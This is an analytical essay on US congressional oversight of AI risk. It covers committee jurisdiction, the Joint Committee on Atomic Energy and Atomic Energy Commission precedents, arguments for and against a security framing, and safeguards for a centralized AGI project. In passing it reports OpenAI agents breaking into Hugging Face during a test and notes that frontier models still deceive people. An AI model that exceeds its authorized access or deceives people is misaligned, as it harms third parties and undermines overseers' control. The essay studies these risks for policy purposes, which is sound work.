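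Congressional committees guard their jurisdictions because a chair who loses a subject also loses influence over the agencies and companies involved. The dispute over Nvidia in November is an example. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that House Republicans excluded the Intelligence Committee from a briefing by Jensen Huang, and that Democrats said they had no part in the decision. The committee had an obvious claim to attend because the scandal concerned a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and Foreign Affairs also had a claim because it oversees chip exports.

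Democratic leaders have promised a broad investigation of the same affair. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, as saying it will cover both Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Unless he assigns it to one committee, several could question the same witnesses about different parts of the affair. A company can exploit this division by telling each committee only what that committee asks about.

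### A special committee on AI

In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a House select committee on AI, which some incoming chairs are resisting. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, supported a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer.

Democrats could create a House select committee by themselves with a simple majority. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers, so Senate Republicans could try to block it with a filibuster. Trump couldn't veto it if the chambers created it by concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign.

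The effect of a congressional committee on AI would depend on its powers. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party can hold hearings and recommend laws, but it can't send a bill to the House floor. An AI committee on that model would take little authority from the existing chairs and could still give the public one place to hear the evidence. A committee that could also send bills to the floor would take more authority from existing committees, but it might produce a law faster because sponsors would not have to satisfy several chairs in turn.

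House members have already tried weaker ways to coordinate. In December 2025, Jeffries set up a Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) lists Lofgren and Pallone as additional co-chairs because of their committee positions. Including them gave their committees a voice and made the commission less threatening to those committees, but the commission could not approve legislation.

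In November 2026, Democrats and Republicans formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it with Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to find out what caused them. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies' willingness to talk.

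### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had a much stronger special committee for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. Both chambers had to send the committee every bill that was primarily about atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

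Unlike most joint committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send legislation to the floor. Its members could prepare matching bills for the House and the Senate, which avoided many of the usual disagreements between the chambers. They also had access to secrets that most of their colleagues never saw, so other members of Congress could vote against the committee's bills but often lacked the information to challenge them.

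The committee shaped policy as well as supervising it. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, its chair, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. Most of the atomic energy commissioners advised against a crash program, but Truman approved development of the bomb in January 1950. The committee also backed nuclear submarines and civilian nuclear power. Critics thought it had become too committed to the success of nuclear technology to question its risks.

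A similar committee for AI could bring together the members who now hear separately about smuggled chips, classified hacking tests and CAISI's evaluations. A permanent staff with security clearances could follow the subject between elections. The old committee's limit on each party's seats would also suit a Congress whose Democratic majority can't override a veto.

AI would be much harder to assign to one committee than atomic energy was. In 1946 the government owned the country's fissionable material and a single commission ran the program, so it was fairly clear which bills belonged to the joint committee. A bill about AI may concern cancer diagnosis, school essays or electricity prices. A joint committee with authority over all of it would take work from nearly every other committee, and their chairs would have good reason to resist. Congress could limit the committee to frontier models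 and catastrophic risks, but it would have to define those terms well enough to settle disputes over which committee should receive a bill.

A committee devoted to AI could also grow too close to the industry. If its members' importance depended on AI, they might come to see a strong AI industry as their own achievement, as the old committee did with nuclear power. Making it responsible only for risk would reduce that danger, though companies in its members' states would still lobby for growth.

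The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy outlasted the commission it supervised by about three years. Several of its longtime leaders had retired, environmental concerns had grown, and other committees wanted a share of energy policy. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation and divided its work among several committees, including Armed Services and the ones now called Foreign Affairs, Science, and Energy and Commerce. Congress abolished the Joint Committee later that year. Those four House committees now each have a claim to part of AI policy.

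## What is gained and lost by treating AI risk as a security matter

A bill's sponsors can steer it toward particular committees and agencies by calling AI a security matter. The label also affects which risks officials look for and how much of their work outsiders can check.

### The case for the security frame

The argument for the security frame has three premises:

1. The gravest harms AI could cause are harms to national security.
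2. Security agencies have the classified knowledge, secure test sites and money to prevent them.
3. Congress passes security measures on AI, while other AI bills stall.

If all of this is true, lawmakers who want to prevent the worst outcomes should present AI risk as a security matter and give security agencies the leading role.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, so the national security agencies would have to take charge. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, also treats AGI as a matter of national and international security, but counts loss of control among the main threats.

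An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would clearly be a security harm. Loss of control is harder to classify, because a high death toll doesn't by itself make something a security matter. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and health agencies led much of the response. A model that escaped its developer's control could be as deadly as an enemy attack, but the cause would be an engineering failure inside an American company. Aviation and reactor regulators have more experience with such failures than the Pentagon's war planners.

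Security agencies know things that companies don't, especially about nuclear weapons and foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But much of the expertise on loss of control is in the AI companies and in nonprofits such as METR. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department, tested how far models could get in a simulated network attack. A civilian body can evidently do this work if it has good staff and access to the models.

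Congress gives far more money to national security than to AI safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon and intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion, while Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. The administration also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. But the Pentagon could spend all $46 billion on computing infrastructure without testing any model for loss of control. The request also depends on a budget reconciliation bill, which Republicans would probably have to pass before they lose their majorities in January.

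### What Congress has passed and what has stalled

Kraus notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 bill. Members of both chambers have also introduced dozens of other bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

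The table compares some of the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Route | Effect on companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI steering committee (Section 1535) | Defense bill | None | Enacted |
| Assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems (Section 1533) | Defense bill | Indirect, through what the Pentagon buys | Enacted |
| Security standards for military AI (Section 1513) | Defense bill | New requirements for Pentagon contractors | Enacted |
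| Ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon (Section 1532) | Defense bill | DeepSeek loses a possible customer | Enacted |
| Limits on American investment in Chinese technology | Defense bill | Less American money for Chinese developers | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act | Defense bill | Chip sellers must give American buyers priority | Dropped |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Separate bill | Government review before release | Died in January 2025 |
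| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Separate bill | Compulsory testing | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Separate bill | Audits, reports and emergency suspension | Not enacted; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Separate bill | A working shutdown mechanism | In committee |
| Superintelligence ban | Separate bill | A ban, and a pause on advanced development | In committee |

The record supports a narrower claim than the third premise. Congress has told the Pentagon how to plan for AI and what to buy, and it has restricted dealings with China. None of the enacted provisions in the table requires an American developer to test a model it doesn't sell to the Pentagon. Bills that would impose such duties have stalled, including the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which its sponsors presented entirely in terms of weapons and hacking.

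The comparison is a little unfair to the newest bills, which are only months old. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and new language on containing models. Lori Trahan was still reworking the bill in December, according to Lau and colleagues.

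The defense bill seems to help AI measures pass more than the security argument does. Senator Rounds first proposed his AGI committee in a separate bill, but Congress enacted it through the defense bill. Defense bills have also carried measures with little connection to defense, such as the 2020 act on coordinating AI research. The Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed as a separate bill in 2025 without its sponsors needing to mention China.

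Security language helps a measure get into the defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it helped shape both chambers' versions of the AGI committee and keep Section 1533 in the final text. Advocacy groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but the claim shows that people who want more AI oversight see the defense bill as a practical way to get it.

People who want less oversight can also use the defense bill. Negotiators dropped a provision overriding state AI laws shortly before Congress passed last year's bill, and Basumallik and colleagues expect there may be another attempt. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Depending on its terms, an exemption could help companies agree to slow down or avoid competing.

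The most promising use of the security argument may be to protect model weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that promotes work on AI risk, Wiblin suggests requiring companies to secure their weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks some measures with support in both parties could win 70 or more Senate votes, though this is a guess by someone who wants such laws. A weight-security requirement would be a security measure that also puts a real duty on American developers, which the enacted provisions don't.

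### The case against the security frame

Critics worry that officials looking for foreign enemies will miss accidents at home. Section 1533 lends this worry some support. It defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon, and excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users and so escape the required assessments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a stage the definition excludes.

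The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves out some accidents, though because of careless drafting rather than a preoccupation with China. Its sponsors were thinking about loss of control, but the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that prompted it.

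Defenders of the security frame can reply that security work can also cover accidents. The Pentagon's AGI committee must consider how people can override AI systems, and Bengio's version of the frame treats loss of control as a main concern. This is a good reply if Congress makes the risk of accidents part of an agency's duties, because otherwise the agency will probably concentrate on the enemies it already studies.

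Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the military push for AI lets technologists make life-or-death decisions in ways that are often "opaque and unaccountable". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They want elected officials and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable before engineers judge whether a system stays within that limit.

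Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, recommended that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they normally accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. For today's US population, that would be roughly 34,000 deaths a year. Many people would find this limit far too high, but they can argue about it because he gave a number. The FRONTIER Act specifies a minimum size for a catastrophe, but not how low its probability must be before a developer may proceed.

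Some secrecy is unavoidable. A list of questions that gets a model to explain bomb design would be useful to terrorists, so testers can't publish it. They could still publish which model they tested, for what kind of danger, and whether it passed. Outsiders would know the result, though they would have to trust it without seeing all the evidence.

A race mindset can also weaken restraint. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He disputes the first, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

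The Pentagon's AI strategy fits his description. Kraus reports that it directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down. Congress asked the Pentagon for testing procedures and security requirements, which officials could easily treat as barriers.

Supporters of racing answer that China will compete whatever Congress calls AI, and that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to frontier models and still can't reliably stop them from deceiving people. Access may still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. He also cites the containment rules that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, in 1975, after pausing some genetic experiments. The experiments resumed under those rules without a documented public health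 incident. This precedent is encouraging, but the biologists were not racing a rival military power.

Abiri objects to only one use of the security framing. He thinks the security risks are a reason for stronger regulation, and he doesn't want AI treated as an ordinary product. He is less convincing when he claims that precaution would have few downsides if AGI never arrived. A long pause would delay useful medicines and software as well as dangerous models.

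Another objection is that treating AI risk as a security matter leaves **harms to workers, children and civil rights** out of the debate. Crowell & Moring describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, for a fund to retrain workers, and a bill by Warner and Rounds for a commission on how AI is changing the job market. Of Rounds's proposals on jobs and AGI, Congress has so far enacted only the one on AGI.

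That doesn't prove one displaced the other. The Take It Down Act became law in the same year as the AGI committee, and bills on children's online safety still have some of the best prospects in the new Congress. A defense bill can also cover civil rights. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, asks Congress to use this year's bill to make the Pentagon protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI. But the defense bill is a poor place to regulate a hiring program or a chatbot for teenagers, so a Congress that legislates on AI mainly through it will tend to neglect the harms they can cause.

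The hardest objection to answer is that treating AI risk as a security matter concentrates power in the executive. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An administration that dislikes a safety rule can use security law against a company that follows it.

Congress can attach conditions to these powers. Section 1061 of last year's defense act, for example, requires the Pentagon to send the defense committees an unclassified notice, with its reasons, within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues would also require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Notice makes abuse easier to detect, but the waiver takes effect even if Congress disagrees with the reasons.

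### The record of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is an example of an agency that both promoted a dangerous technology and judged its safety. The 1954 act that opened nuclear power to private companies required the commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. The commission also remained responsible for making and testing nuclear weapons.

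On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was about 15 million. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Lewis Strauss, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrongly suggested that the boat had been inside the danger zone. The commission didn't publish a full account of the fallout hazard until February 1955.

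The commission also reassured people who lived near its test site in Nevada. After tests in 1953, ranchers in Utah lost more than 4,000 sheep, and the commission concluded that radiation wasn't to blame. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them found that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a plausible range from 11,000 to 212,000. In 1990 Congress apologized and set up a compensation program.

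Secrecy about weapons might explain some of this, but the commission behaved similarly with civilian reactors. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted the safety of a planned reactor near Detroit. The commission kept their report from the public and approved construction. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring that the advisers' reports on reactor licenses be made public. The reactor partially melted down in 1966 but released little radiation.

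The Atomic Energy Commission published a study in 1957 estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths, and the commission withheld it until 1973. Officials feared that people would mistake estimates of what could happen for estimates of what was likely. But the update contained no weapon secrets, and publishing it would mainly have embarrassed an industry that the commission was trying to build.

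Outside scrutiny eventually helped. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics questioned the commission's rules for emergency cooling systems, and some of its own experts admitted to doubts. The commission then lowered its temperature limit for the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The next year Congress abolished the commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing, and another new agency took over research, promotion and weapons.

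This history weakens the claim by Khlaaf and Myers West that the United States set nuclear safety standards largely through democratic deliberation. Much of that deliberation came late, after officials had withheld evidence. But the history supports their broader point that experts with an interest in a technology shouldn't decide alone how much risk the public will bear.

The main lesson for AI is that a regulator's independence matters more than whether it is civilian or military. The Atomic Energy Commission was civilian throughout, but it still had a conflict of interest because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. A safety office in the Commerce Department could have the same conflict, and one in the Pentagon could face pressure to approve models that commanders want. Congress could reduce both problems by giving the regulator no duty to promote AI and requiring it to publish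 its safety findings.

Separating promotion from regulation isn't enough by itself. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened. A presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Other critics have since complained that the agency is too cautious and has made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build.

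The history also can't show how AI would fare under a security agency, because nobody knows whether the Army would have done better or worse than the AEC. The AEC's failures are a single case from a time when the government owned the weapons program and financed much of the reactor research. Private companies lead AI development, so an AI regulator might have less interest in a project's success but also know less about it.

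### Proposals for a centralized government project

A government AGI project would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC, because the government would be judging the safety of something it was building. The US-China commission has already recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three ways to set one up: nationalizing AI companies, starting a new government project or forming a partnership with industry. The project would probably also have to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones, since a single project can't control AGI if others are free to build it.

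The strongest arguments for centralization concern theft and competition among American companies. The government could guard one project more closely than several companies, and the project's managers could stop for a safety test without losing customers to a rival. But a thief would need to get into only one place to steal the best model, and whoever controlled the project would control AGI.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should build AGI this way, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies. She proposes seven safety features:

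- Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities quickly and have protected ways to object.
- Staff or leaders could pause work in an emergency, and development would stop at agreed risk limits.
- Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model.
- Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' judgment.
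- A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as theft, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board would limit how far AI systems could speed up their own development.

She would require safety reports at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. If effective compute grew tenfold, requiring a report at each doubling would produce three reports, at two, four and eight times the starting level, while requiring one at each sixfold increase would produce only one. By her account, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework used doublings and Google DeepMind's used sixfold increases.

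For emergencies, she suggests copying the government's system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1959, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Like the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, a copy would help only after someone had noticed a problem.

The board is the most important of these protections. The atomic energy commissioners who opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb could only advise President Truman. A board with legal power to block a training run could stop a similar decision about AGI. That power would be weak, however, if the president could replace any member who voted no.

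Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to be willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That would be difficult for officials whose budget, staff and reputation depended on building it first. Most of her safeguards are inside the project, so the people checking its safety would often work for the organization they might have to stop.

The better precedent for a secret AGI project is the nuclear weapons program, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never took over. For years after 1974, the agencies that made the weapons also largely judged the safety of their own plants, and several sites became badly contaminated. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee the plants. The energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations but can reject them, so an AGI board with a veto would have more power than this one.
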